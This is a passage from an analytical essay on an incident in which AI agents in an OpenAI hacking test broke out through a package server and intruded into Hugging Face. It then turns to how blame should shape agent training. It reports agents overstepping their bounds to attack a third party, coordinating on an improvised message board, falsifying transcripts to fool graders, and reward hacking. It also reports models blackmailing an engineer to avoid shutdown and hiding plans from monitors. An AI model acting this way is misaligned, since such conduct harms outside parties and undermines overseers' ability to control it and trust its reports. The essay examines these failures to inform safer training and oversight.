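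| Its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in | Gives no method | That the alert would have occurred, and that staff would have acted on it |

The hundredfold drop comes from an experiment that did not replay the incident. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't say how many runs it made or which model it used. It had stopped running the research model on 25 July, so the experiments may have used another one. It also describes the production harness as belonging to ChatGPT in one passage and to Codex, its coding tool, in another.

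Even a real hundredfold drop might not have prevented the break-in. If it had applied equally to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Those seven would have had far less help, but the agent that found Hugging Face credentials on 10 July only had to find them once.

OpenAI would object that production settings were never a realistic option, because the test measures what models can do without safeguards. That is a good reason to turn off the filters that block hacking, but a weaker reason to leave out instructions to stay within bounds, since an agent could follow those instructions and still attack its assigned target.

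The reviewer test used real records, so it provides some evidence about the incident itself. But a record can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, and these agents rarely gave up. To find out, OpenAI would have to restore the situation, block the flagged action and let the agent continue. The test also gives no false alarm rate, which matters because staff who receive many false alarms may start ignoring alarms.

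OpenAI's statement about monitoring compares the hypothetical alert with the start of the break-in on 11 July, not with the actual alert on 19 July, so the hypothetical alert would have come about nine days before the real one. This is plausible because the agents often discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI designed the current system after studying this incident, so detecting it would be weak evidence of how well the system would detect a different one. Staff also received alerts on 27 June and 5 July but did not prevent the break-in. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and that rule may matter more than an earlier alert.

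Some counterfactuals are fairly clear without an experiment. If OpenAI had not restarted the tests on 7 July, the agents that broke into Hugging Face that week would not have been running. The restart was therefore a but-for cause of this break-in, although a later restart might have led to another.

It is less certain that the advice of 27 June made a difference. If OpenAI had stopped that run, it might have started a similar one soon afterwards, as it did in July. The advice mattered only if stopping the run would have led staff to understand the message board before the next one. Acting on the signs in May could have had a larger effect, because the research model might then have had less training in an environment with such a board.

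Outside investigators can't easily settle these points by rerunning the test. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. Forlini notes that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents.

### Reading the logs for a responsible step

Automated failure attribution looks for one decisive error in one run, but here more than a thousand runs affected one another. If an investigator treats them as a single trajectory, a rule that favours early errors might select the first note in May, while one that favours the last chance to prevent the harm would select a step much closer to the break-in. Neither rule would select the restart unless the log included decisions by OpenAI's managers.

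Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages and had an AI model look for the agent that wrote each one. It found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and the probable writer of six more. Investigators working from a log at this scale can therefore be fairly confident about which agent wrote what.

They can be less confident about why. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and instances of that model had taken part in the intrusion. The model missed a large amount of data in one draft, invented differences between datasets in another, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it was lying, but say they might not have noticed. Analysing the same transcripts with another company's model would be a useful check.

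### Who would be in a Shapley calculation

A list of parties could include the research model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the people who trained and tested the models, the on-call staff, and the managers who restarted the tests. It could also include JFrog, which makes the package server, and ExploitGym's creators, who unintentionally included impossible tasks in it. Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses, and some of its users had left their credentials exposed on the internet.

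Listing the agents individually makes the result almost meaningless. Suppose, as a simplification, that the break-in required the restart, a flaw in the package server, a flaw in Hugging Face's systems and at least one willing agent. If the agents count as one party, each of the four gets a share of 1/4. Now suppose there are 700 agents, any one of which would have been enough. An agent makes the difference only if the other three parties come before every agent in the order. The agents' combined share is therefore

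3! × 700! / 703! ≈ 1 in 58 million

and the other three get almost exactly 1/3 each. If all 700 agents had been necessary, their combined share would instead have been 700/703, or 99.6%.

Many of the agents were replaceable because they copied one another's work, but Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. It makes more sense to count all agents running the same model as one party, because a developer can change the model but can't usefully hold each instance to account.

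OpenAI's share also depends on whether it counts as one party. If the restart and the agents are separate parties and OpenAI answers for both, its share is 1/2, but if OpenAI is a single party, its share falls to 1/3 for the same conduct. An investigator should therefore report the share for each decision before adding up a total for any company.

Choosing the reference conduct is just as hard. Comparing JFrog with a company whose software has no undiscovered flaws would hold it to a standard that no company meets. Comparing Hugging Face with a perfectly secure company would assign part of the loss to the victim. Shares based on these comparisons would describe influence rather than fault, and the published evidence doesn't include the probabilities needed to calculate them.

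### The cut sets

For a fault tree, a suitable top event is "OpenAI's agents gain access to Hugging Face's production systems". A simplified version looks like this:

- The agents gain access if all of these happen (AND):
  - Some agents look for a way round their task.
  - They reach the internet, in either of two ways (OR):
    - through a flaw in the package server;
    - through the limited web access that OpenAI allows for some research tasks.
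  - They find credentials and a weakness in Hugging Face's systems.
  - Nobody stops them in time.

The tree has two minimal cut sets, one for each route to the internet. Agents used the first route in July. In May, some agents with web access had got partway along the second by using other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July break-in, but the May incident shows that securing the package server would not have removed every route.

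The message board might belong in both cut sets, depending on whether one persistent agent could have gotten into Hugging Face without discoveries shared by others. A single agent did most of the confirmed break-in, but it could draw on what others had shared, so the record is inconclusive.

An analyst drawing the tree on 6 July would probably have counted the rebuilt server as a barrier. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had found new weaknesses and reached the internet again. OpenAI's repair was sensible but covered only the routes the company knew about.

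The number of agents also matters. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. With 20,000 independent agents, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The tree must therefore use the probability for a whole batch of agents. A test that finds no misconduct in a few hundred runs would provide little evidence about that probability.

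The agents also did not act independently. When the intrusion escalated, 533 agents had already been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. They shared the same training and could see what the others were doing, so having agents supervise one another would have added little protection. Several asked the board for permission to do what their instructions forbade, though other agents had no authority to grant it.

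A CAST investigation would pay more attention to who knew what. In June, responders worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. This feedback didn't reach the leaders who handled the next incident in July and decided whether the tests could resume. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* identifies another weakness in the wider system. Hugging Face reported that restrictions on commercial AI models, meant to prevent misuse, had hampered its own defence.

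### The on-call staff under just culture

The advice of 27 June looks bad now because we know what followed. OpenAI reports that the alert was for a port sweep (a scan for ways into other machines) inside its research environment. To judge the advice fairly, an investigator would also need to know what the on-call staff thought the agents could do, whether any rule told them when to stop a test, and who made the final decision. OpenAI's account doesn't cover any of this.

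The available facts fit at-risk behaviour better than recklessness. The staff investigated the alert and correctly traced it to a test in which models were supposed to hack something. They may have seen unusual hacking in a hacking test as a nuisance rather than a danger. But they knew that the agents were using the server in ways nobody had intended, so this was more than a slip. The just-culture response would be to coach the staff and give them a clear rule for stopping a test.

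The substitution test also favours the on-call staff. A team that saw similar activity in May did not get it stopped. In July, other people had stronger evidence, including an administrator-level break-in, and the tests still resumed within two days. If several groups at the company responded in much the same way, replacing the on-call staff would probably have changed little. OpenAI's remedies support this conclusion, since the company now plans to define which behaviour requires escalation and who can halt a test.

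A similar review should cover whoever approved the restart. These people had rebuilt the server, blocked the known weaknesses and told JFrog about the flaw, which someone consciously disregarding a risk would not do. But they had more information than the June staff and more time to consider it. If anyone had told them about the message board and they went ahead to keep to a schedule, it would be fair to call them reckless. If nobody had told them, the company needs to find out why. To limit hindsight bias, a panel could judge the restart alongside other decisions to resume tests, without knowing how any of them turned out.

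The agents' conduct shows the three signs of a counterpart to recklessness. Their instructions excluded other methods, many acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and they could have stopped. Some noted that they had no way to contact a human, but they didn't look for a way, and they didn't need anyone's help to give up. This is a reason to withdraw the model, as OpenAI did.

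Just culture also depends on whether staff feel able to raise concerns. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues find it "telling" that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about internal processes. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reports that OpenAI accuses them of breaking rules on sensitive information and denies that the firings were about safety. The researchers dispute this. Whoever is right, colleagues who don't know which account to believe have a reason not to speak up.

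In law, the earlier warnings would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the incident was unforeseeable. By early July, the company knew that agents in its tests could take over a server and reach systems they weren't supposed to. A court would still have to decide whether the repairs of 5 and 6 July amounted to reasonable care.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

Some agents falsified parts of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7%. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in such tampering. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. The false entries were small and obvious tests, and the researchers found no agent that had managed to erase its earlier actions.

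OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the false entries found in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI means that its logs still show the agents preparing to tamper. Neither document explains the discrepancy. OpenAI could resolve it by comparing the altered transcripts with the logs its monitors used.

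The true figure could be higher than 7%, because the search missed at least one known case and more skilful tampering would be harder to find. Most transcripts are also missing a little of the agent's activity. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained wide access to its systems, so someone should check the copy for later changes. Wijk and colleagues think significant changes are unlikely, because they saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed.

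Records from outside OpenAI confirm the main facts. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package server. The AI Incident Database mentions a separate technical reconstruction from September, which OpenAI called consistent with activity it was already investigating. The altered transcripts therefore cast little doubt on whether OpenAI's agents broke in. They matter more for judging individual agents, since a false entry could hide what one of them did.

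### The official inquiries

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August, according to Gold's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The attorney general's office is examining whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight broke the state's consumer protection laws, Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

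California opened an investigation in September and later served a subpoena for details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Duball (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*) also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up its inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Delaware's Department of Justice has also served a subpoena, a year after it approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues list further inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of Montana and Florida.

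As of early November 2026, none of these accounts reported a finding of fault. A subpoena only requires a company to hand over information, but that could include details missing from the published reports, such as the agents' exact prompt, the June discussion about stopping the run, and who approved the restart. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent must also answer for the incident, because attorneys general obtained commitments about this kind of safety decision when the company restructured.

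## Whether blame should shape how agents are trained

After the July break-in, OpenAI withdrew the research model and began changing how it trains new ones. A developer that knows which decision led to a failure can go further and penalise that decision in training. The case for doing so rests on three claims:

1. The verdict identifies what the agent did wrong.
2. Training against that conduct makes a repeat less likely.
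3. The training does no greater harm elsewhere.

In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) support connecting diagnosis with improvement. They argue that developers don't know what to improve without a reliable diagnosis, and that a diagnosis has little practical value if nobody acts on it. They also find that most multi-agent systems have no way to turn a diagnosis into a change in how the agents work together.

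### Credit among several agents

Developers train agents largely through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times and gets a numerical score, the reward, for each attempt. Training makes actions that led to high scores more likely and those that led to low scores less likely. If several agents worked on the task, the developer also has to work out how much each one's actions contributed to the reward, a problem called credit assignment.

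Suppose the reviewer in the deletion example is also an AI agent, the instruction is ambiguous, and the reward is −1 if the company loses its records and 0 otherwise. The simplest rule gives both agents the same reward. Under that rule, if the first agent picks the production store and the reviewer refuses, the first agent gets 0, the same as if it had picked the test store. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that shared rewards can encourage free-riding, in which an agent benefits from its teammates' work without contributing.

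A difference reward compares the team's reward with what the team would have received without the agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. In the version described by Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, a default action takes the place of what agent a did:

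Dᵃ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u⁻ᵃ, cᵃ))

Here r is the team's reward, s the state of the environment, u the actions of all the agents, u⁻ᵃ the actions of everyone except a, and cᵃ the default action. If the first agent's default is to pick the test store, its difference reward after the deletion is −1 − 0 = −1. If the reviewer's default is to refuse, the reviewer also gets −1. The difference reward expresses the but-for test as a number and has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to choose the default. It also usually requires a simulator to compute what would have happened.

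Foerster and colleagues proposed a method called COMA that needs no default action. It compares an agent's action with the agent's own usual behaviour. A separate model, the critic, learns to predict Q(s, u), the total reward to expect if the agents take the actions u in state s. The score for agent a, called its advantage, is

Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′ᵃ | τᵃ) Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′ᵃ))

The sum runs over every action u′ᵃ that the agent could have taken, and πᵃ(u′ᵃ | τᵃ) is the probability that it takes that action given its own history τᵃ. The other agents' actions stay fixed. After an ambiguous instruction, and with a reviewer who approves the first agent's request, the advantages are:

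| Decision | How often | Reward | Usual reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent picks the production store | 40% | −1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| First agent picks the test store | 60% | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Reviewer approves a wrong request | 90% | −1 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Reviewer refuses a wrong request | 10% | 0 | −0.9 | +0.9 |

The reviewer's approval has an advantage of only −0.1, because the reviewer nearly always approves. An investigator who read these advantages as shares of blame would conclude that the reviewer had hardly contributed. The advantages are useful for training, where most of the signal for improving the reviewer comes from its rare refusals, each with an advantage of 0.9. A developer that trained only on incidents would miss these refusals, because incident investigators study failures.

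In tests on the computer game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit, COMA performed significantly better on average than similar methods. But an agent in that game chooses from a short list of actions, whereas a language model's action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list.

### Replaying a team's messages

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) solves this by sampling. Its method, C3, goes back to one point in a run and has the same agent write several alternative messages. The rest of the team then finishes the task several times from each alternative. Each alternative's score is its average reward minus the average reward of the others.

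In the deletion example, a request to delete the production store would average −0.9, because the reviewer misses 90% of such requests, and a request to delete the test store would average 0. With enough samples, the advantages would be −0.54 and +0.36 respectively. They would be the same if the reviewer had refused the original request, so C3 penalises a near miss as well as a loss. It avoids outcome bias in much the same way as a panel that judges approvals without knowing how they turned out.

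Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a pair of agents built on a small model. One agent plans the solution to a maths problem and the other carries it out. With four continuations per alternative, C3's ranking of the messages correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh continuations, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The ranking from a critic trained on the same runs correlated at only 0.29 with the reference. Two such reference rankings correlated with each other at 0.73.

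C3 also produced a better team. On MATH500, a set of difficult maths problems, the pair trained with C3 got 82.8% right, compared with 74.5% for the pair trained with a shared score and 69.3% for the pair trained with a critic. On the easier GSM8K problems, C3 and the shared score tied at 93.4%.

These results may not carry over to longer chains. Chen and colleagues checked whether two halves of the same data ranked the alternatives for a team's first message in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for two agents but 0.01 for a chain of ten, where the first agent's wording made little difference to the final answer and random variation obscured that difference. C3's guarantee also holds only if the record contains everything that affects later steps, or if the replay draws any missing random element afresh. A maths problem easily meets this condition, but a production store that no longer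 exists does not.

Other methods estimate what would have happened without the agent. CCPO, from Li and colleagues, compares the team's result with the result after removing one agent. It often improved the performance of pairs of agents on maths problems, though the gains varied across models and datasets. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which trains a planner and the workers it directs. SHARP is named after the Shapley value, but calculating that value exactly would take too many runs, so the method masks one worker's contribution to a run and measures how far the final score falls.

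On four collections of research questions, SHARP's average score was 32.56, against 30.81 for the best method without individual credit. The share of workers with a harmful effect fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, but this is weak evidence of better teamwork because "harmful" means a negative score on the same measure that guided the training. SHARP also calculates the planner's individual credit from the workers' positive scores and treats negative ones as zero, so this part of the reward doesn't distinguish a planner that assigns a harmful task from one that assigns a useless task.

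Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent measures the value of having the agent at all rather than the value of the message it sent. This error is the same for every message the agent could have sent at that point, so it doesn't affect which message looks best. But it does distort comparisons between agents, and that matters more for blame than for training.

Some methods have a language model estimate how a run would have gone instead of rerunning it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) recommends labelling such estimates as proxies unless somebody has checked them against restored states. Liu and Li rank counterfactual replay above methods that trace which information a step used, and rank both above proxy scores. Verdicts from reading a log are also a poor basis for training, since even the better methods find the responsible step in only about half of short logs. Random mistakes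 might average out over thousands of runs, but if a method tends to blame whichever agent wrote the most, training would keep pushing that agent in the wrong direction.

### Why a share of blame makes a poor penalty

Even an accurate Shapley share of blame can be the wrong thing to train on, because an agent's blame can rise when its conduct improves. In the game from Triantafyllou and colleagues, an agent that switched from action 0 to action 1 improved the team's reward but got more blame. If training used that blame as a penalty, the agent would learn to go back to action 0, the worse choice.

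Difference rewards don't have this problem. As Foerster and colleagues point out, the subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so any action that raises the agent's score also raises the team's reward. With 0 as the default action, the same switch raises the agent's difference reward from 0 to 0.9. However, difference rewards don't add up to the total loss. This would be a serious defect in a court dividing damages, but it is harmless in training because nobody has to pay for the loss.

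All these methods take the reward as given. If the reward leaves out a kind of harm, training with even an exact calculation of credit will strengthen the behavior that caused it.

### Rewards that strengthened bad conduct

OpenAI describes this happening during its own training. An agent had to publish a post on a test social media site and make its "updated" time read a particular value, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had full control of the computer, gave itself the same access, changed the time and earned the reward. C3 would have correctly identified taking control of the computer as the step that earned the reward, and training would have made that step more likely.

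OpenAI reviewed past runs and found that this kind of probing increased over one of the training runs behind the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common throughout that run, but the more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this habit spread from legitimate training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents is useful. In that case, no single decision by an agent would be a good one to penalise, and the developer has to teach agents the difference between a channel it provided and one they improvised.

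The line between cheating and an acceptable shortcut isn't always clear. According to OpenAI, most of the cheating involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Developers sometimes want an agent to find shortcuts, and penalizing every unexpected method could produce one that gives up too easily.

OpenAI now plans changes at each stage of training:

| Stage | Planned changes |
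|---|---|
| Pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text | More material on destructive actions, unauthorised access and harm to third parties, and stricter filtering of AI-generated text |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward models that discourage unsafe conduct across all kinds of task, training in honesty about actions and failures, and practice in resisting messages from unverified channels |
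| Supervision of training runs | Thresholds of severity that determine when staff must contain or correct a problem |
| Testing | Alignment tests for models that only OpenAI's own staff use, and audits that look for new kinds of misconduct |

These measures correct the reward as well as the agent, which is appropriate if the reward was part of the cause. But the plan includes no measurements of how well they work, and several depend on reward models that can fail to detect misconduct or score it as success.

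### Whether a correction carries over

A penalty for one failure may prevent only failures that look like it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They studied Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. To correct this, they trained a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. They also tried adding the reasons for the good behaviour, and training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

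| Training material | Amount (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users in difficult situations | 3 million | About 1% |

The examples that most resembled the failure helped little until they included reasons. The advice conversations resembled it least but worked as well as 28 times as much material about similar dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles for Claude.

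Direct training also did not improve the model's behaviour in broader audits it had not been trained for. Kutasov and colleagues consider this dangerous because the problem remains but the test no longer reveals it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, almost never blackmailed anyone after such training, but in situations unlike the training examples it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

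The deletion example raises the same difficulty. If the developer penalises the agent for deleting the production store, the agent may learn to avoid stores with "production" in their names. It might still guess what an operator means by "cancel the duplicate orders" instead of checking. Training the agent on many kinds of irreversible action, and explaining why it should check first, would be more likely to help. The developer would need to test whether it had helped by using tools and wording that were not in the training.

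Kutasov and colleagues accept that direct training makes sense for narrow problems, such as one specific trick for getting round a model's safeguards. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. They traced their company's problem mainly to a gap in safety training, almost all of which had used ordinary conversations without tools, whereas OpenAI's tasks had actively rewarded the conduct. Adding good examples can fill a gap, but a reward that keeps reinforcing misconduct would work against them.

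More recent experience gives little reason to assume that corrections will carry over to other contexts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on advice conversations, which show only that a correction can carry over. Lindsey also sees a growing need to investigate the root causes of misbehaviour, including what a model was "thinking" when it acted. It is also unclear whether corrections last. When Anthropic had AI agents develop training fixes for ten measurable failures, it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

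### Errors that agents hide or pass on

Penalizing an agent for errors can reduce the number people detect without reducing the number it makes. The agent can avoid a penalty by behaving better, by making its mistakes harder to find, or by shifting the blame to someone else. Training reinforces whichever of these it tries successfully.

If a developer penalises the agent responsible for the last step that could have prevented the loss, the first agent in the deletion example could lower its penalty by sending the reviewer a vague request, such as "delete the old test data as instructed". The reviewer would have even less to check the request against and would miss more errors, but would take the blame for them. Penalising the earliest error instead would favour an agent that waits for another to commit itself first. C3 is less vulnerable to the use of vague requests to shift blame, because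 it scores a message by the losses that follow, whoever acts last.

Having agents grade one another creates a similar incentive, since an agent may gain by rating a teammate poorly. SEPO, a second method from Li and colleagues, uses agents' ratings of themselves and their peers, but it constrains those ratings and gives more weight to the task's outcome.

In the July incident, agents tried to hide their cheating from an automated scorer that they expected to check for it. OpenAI reports that they sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs, for example by injecting malicious code into the scorer's environment, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI could identify these plans because the agents described them very openly in their written reasoning. If a developer used that reasoning to decide penalties, future agents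 would have a reason to leave such plans out of it.

### Rewarding honest reports

Whether an agent admits its errors in training depends on what an admission costs it. Suppose a developer imposes a penalty f for every fault it learns about and gives a reward b for every report that it hasn't shown to be false. It discovers a false denial with probability d. An agent that admits a fault gets b − f. An agent that denies it gets b if the denial succeeds and −f if it fails, which averages (1 − d)b − df. Admitting the fault pays better only if

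b > f(1 − d)/d

If the developer catches half of all false denials, the reward for an honest report has to be larger than the penalty for the fault. If it catches one in ten, the reward has to be more than nine times the penalty.

The difficulty disappears if an admission can never trigger or increase a penalty, though the developer may still penalise faults it finds by other means. The agent then loses nothing by admitting a fault, but loses the reward for honesty if the developer catches it in a false denial. It therefore has an incentive to be honest as long as the developer catches some false denials, however few.

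In OpenAI's research on "confessions", a model gives its main answer and then writes a confession about whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't change the reward for the main answer.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) also taught honesty by example, training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. In half of them, the model answers a question correctly and confirms this when the user asks. In the other half, it gives a wrong answer and then admits it. The exchanges didn't mention tools or secret objectives.

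They then gave the model four much longer tasks, each with a hidden objective that it had to keep confidential. In one, it had to book flights for visitors to a conference but secretly use only American Airlines, although those flights cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the model had been pursuing a hidden objective:

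| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of hidden objectives (F1 score, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective recovered | 0% | 28–100%, depending on the task |

The trained model falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of cases where it had none. When the researchers also supplied an innocent cover story, the admissions were just as detailed in three of the four tasks. The 770 exchanges about school facts had a surprisingly broad effect, which shows that some lessons carry over to very different situations.

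The training made the model more honest, but the model still carried out the hidden objectives about as often as before. The result is also a limited guide to real incidents. The hidden objective was in the model's instructions, so the model could admit to it by reading them, and it did so whether or not it had achieved the objective. An agent that sincerely mistook the production store for the right one has no such objective to admit. And because the model learned from examples, without penalties for its faults, the experiment doesn't show whether it would stay honest if admissions led to penalties during training.

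### How far the comparison with just culture goes

Aviation protects incident reports by separating learning from punishment. A developer can likewise use an agent's admissions to fix tasks, tools and monitoring without using them to penalize the agent.

But the protection works differently for agents. A nurse may stay silent for fear of losing a job, and a credible promise from the hospital can reduce that fear. An agent has no career to protect, and while telling it that honest reports are safe may change what it writes in that run, its behaviour after training depends on how the developer calculates the reward. If admissions sometimes reduce the reward by accident, for example because a grader reads them along with the main answer, training will discourage honesty regardless of what the agent was told.

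Just culture does not protect reckless conduct from punishment, partly because reckless people may deserve it. The same exception in an agent's training would reward the agent for hiding its most dangerous actions. Since nobody needs to settle what the agent deserves, the developer can avoid penalizing it for anything it admits and deal with the danger separately, by restricting its permissions or taking it out of use.

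Even then, a developer can discourage honesty without noticing. Suppose it trains several versions of a model and releases the one that admits the fewest faults. No admission has lowered a reward, but the developer may have selected the version that conceals the most. It should instead compare the versions by counting their faults independently. Hospitals face a milder form of this problem when managers treat a low number of error reports as a sign of safe care.

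OpenAI's plan includes training in honesty about failures and reward models that discourage misconduct. It doesn't specify whether an agent's honest report can count against the agent. By the arithmetic above, the answer could determine whether the two parts of the plan support or undermine each other.

### The case for changing the surroundings first

The rival view is that agents are the wrong place to start. On this view, a company should first correct the tasks, permissions and instructions that made the failure likely, and penalties should fall on the developers and deployers who control them. The deletion example supports this to a large extent:

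| Change | Share of tasks that end in permanent loss |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Training cuts the agent's wrong choices after an ambiguous instruction from 40% to 5% | 2.5% |
| Operators always give clear instructions | 2.0% |
| The storage tool gets an undo function that works 95% of the time | 0.44% |

The undo function helps most. It works whichever party made the mistake, even if no one finds the responsible step or the lesson doesn't carry over to new situations, and it gives no agent a reason to hide anything. But it protects just this company. Only the developer can stop the same model from guessing which store to delete for other customers.

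OpenAI's preliminary tests support the same conclusion. Its production harness and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer without further training, while the first attempt by Kutasov and colleagues to train away a similar failure reduced it by only about a third. These figures concern different models and kinds of misconduct, so they don't show that instructions generally work better than training. But they do show that a developer should try changing the harness and instructions, which takes less work than training, before concluding that the model needs a penalty.

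Correcting the tasks has limits too. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that the number of tasks and unstable infrastructure make it difficult to ensure every one can be solved as intended. Agents in ordinary use will also meet tasks they can't complete. Developers could therefore deliberately include some impossible tasks in training and reward agents for stopping and reporting the obstacle. This would train agents without blaming them, because developers would be rewarding conduct they want in general rather than judging a past incident.

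A reasonable response to the deletion would be to add the undo function and a menu of stores first, then train the model on a wide range of ambiguous requests for irreversible actions. The incident would be one test case among many. Using it as the main training example would be a mistake, because the developer could then infer less from the model's success on that case about how it handles others.

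Penalties in training also don't affect the people who made the other decisions. Lowering a research model's reward wouldn't have changed who could restart OpenAI's hacking tests in July, and retraining the agent in the deletion example would leave its deployer free to connect it to another tool without an undo function. Legal liability can apply to both companies and lets them find the most effective fix, which may well include training. It works best when it follows what each company controls. A deployer usually can't retrain a model but can restrict its permissions, while a developer can retrain the model but may never see the deployer's logs.

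However, companies respond to penalties much as agents in training do. A company that is penalized only for incidents that come to light has a reason to avoid looking for them and to keep quiet about those it finds. The inequality for honest reports also applies here, with the regulator in the developer's place. One answer is compulsory reporting, as in aviation.
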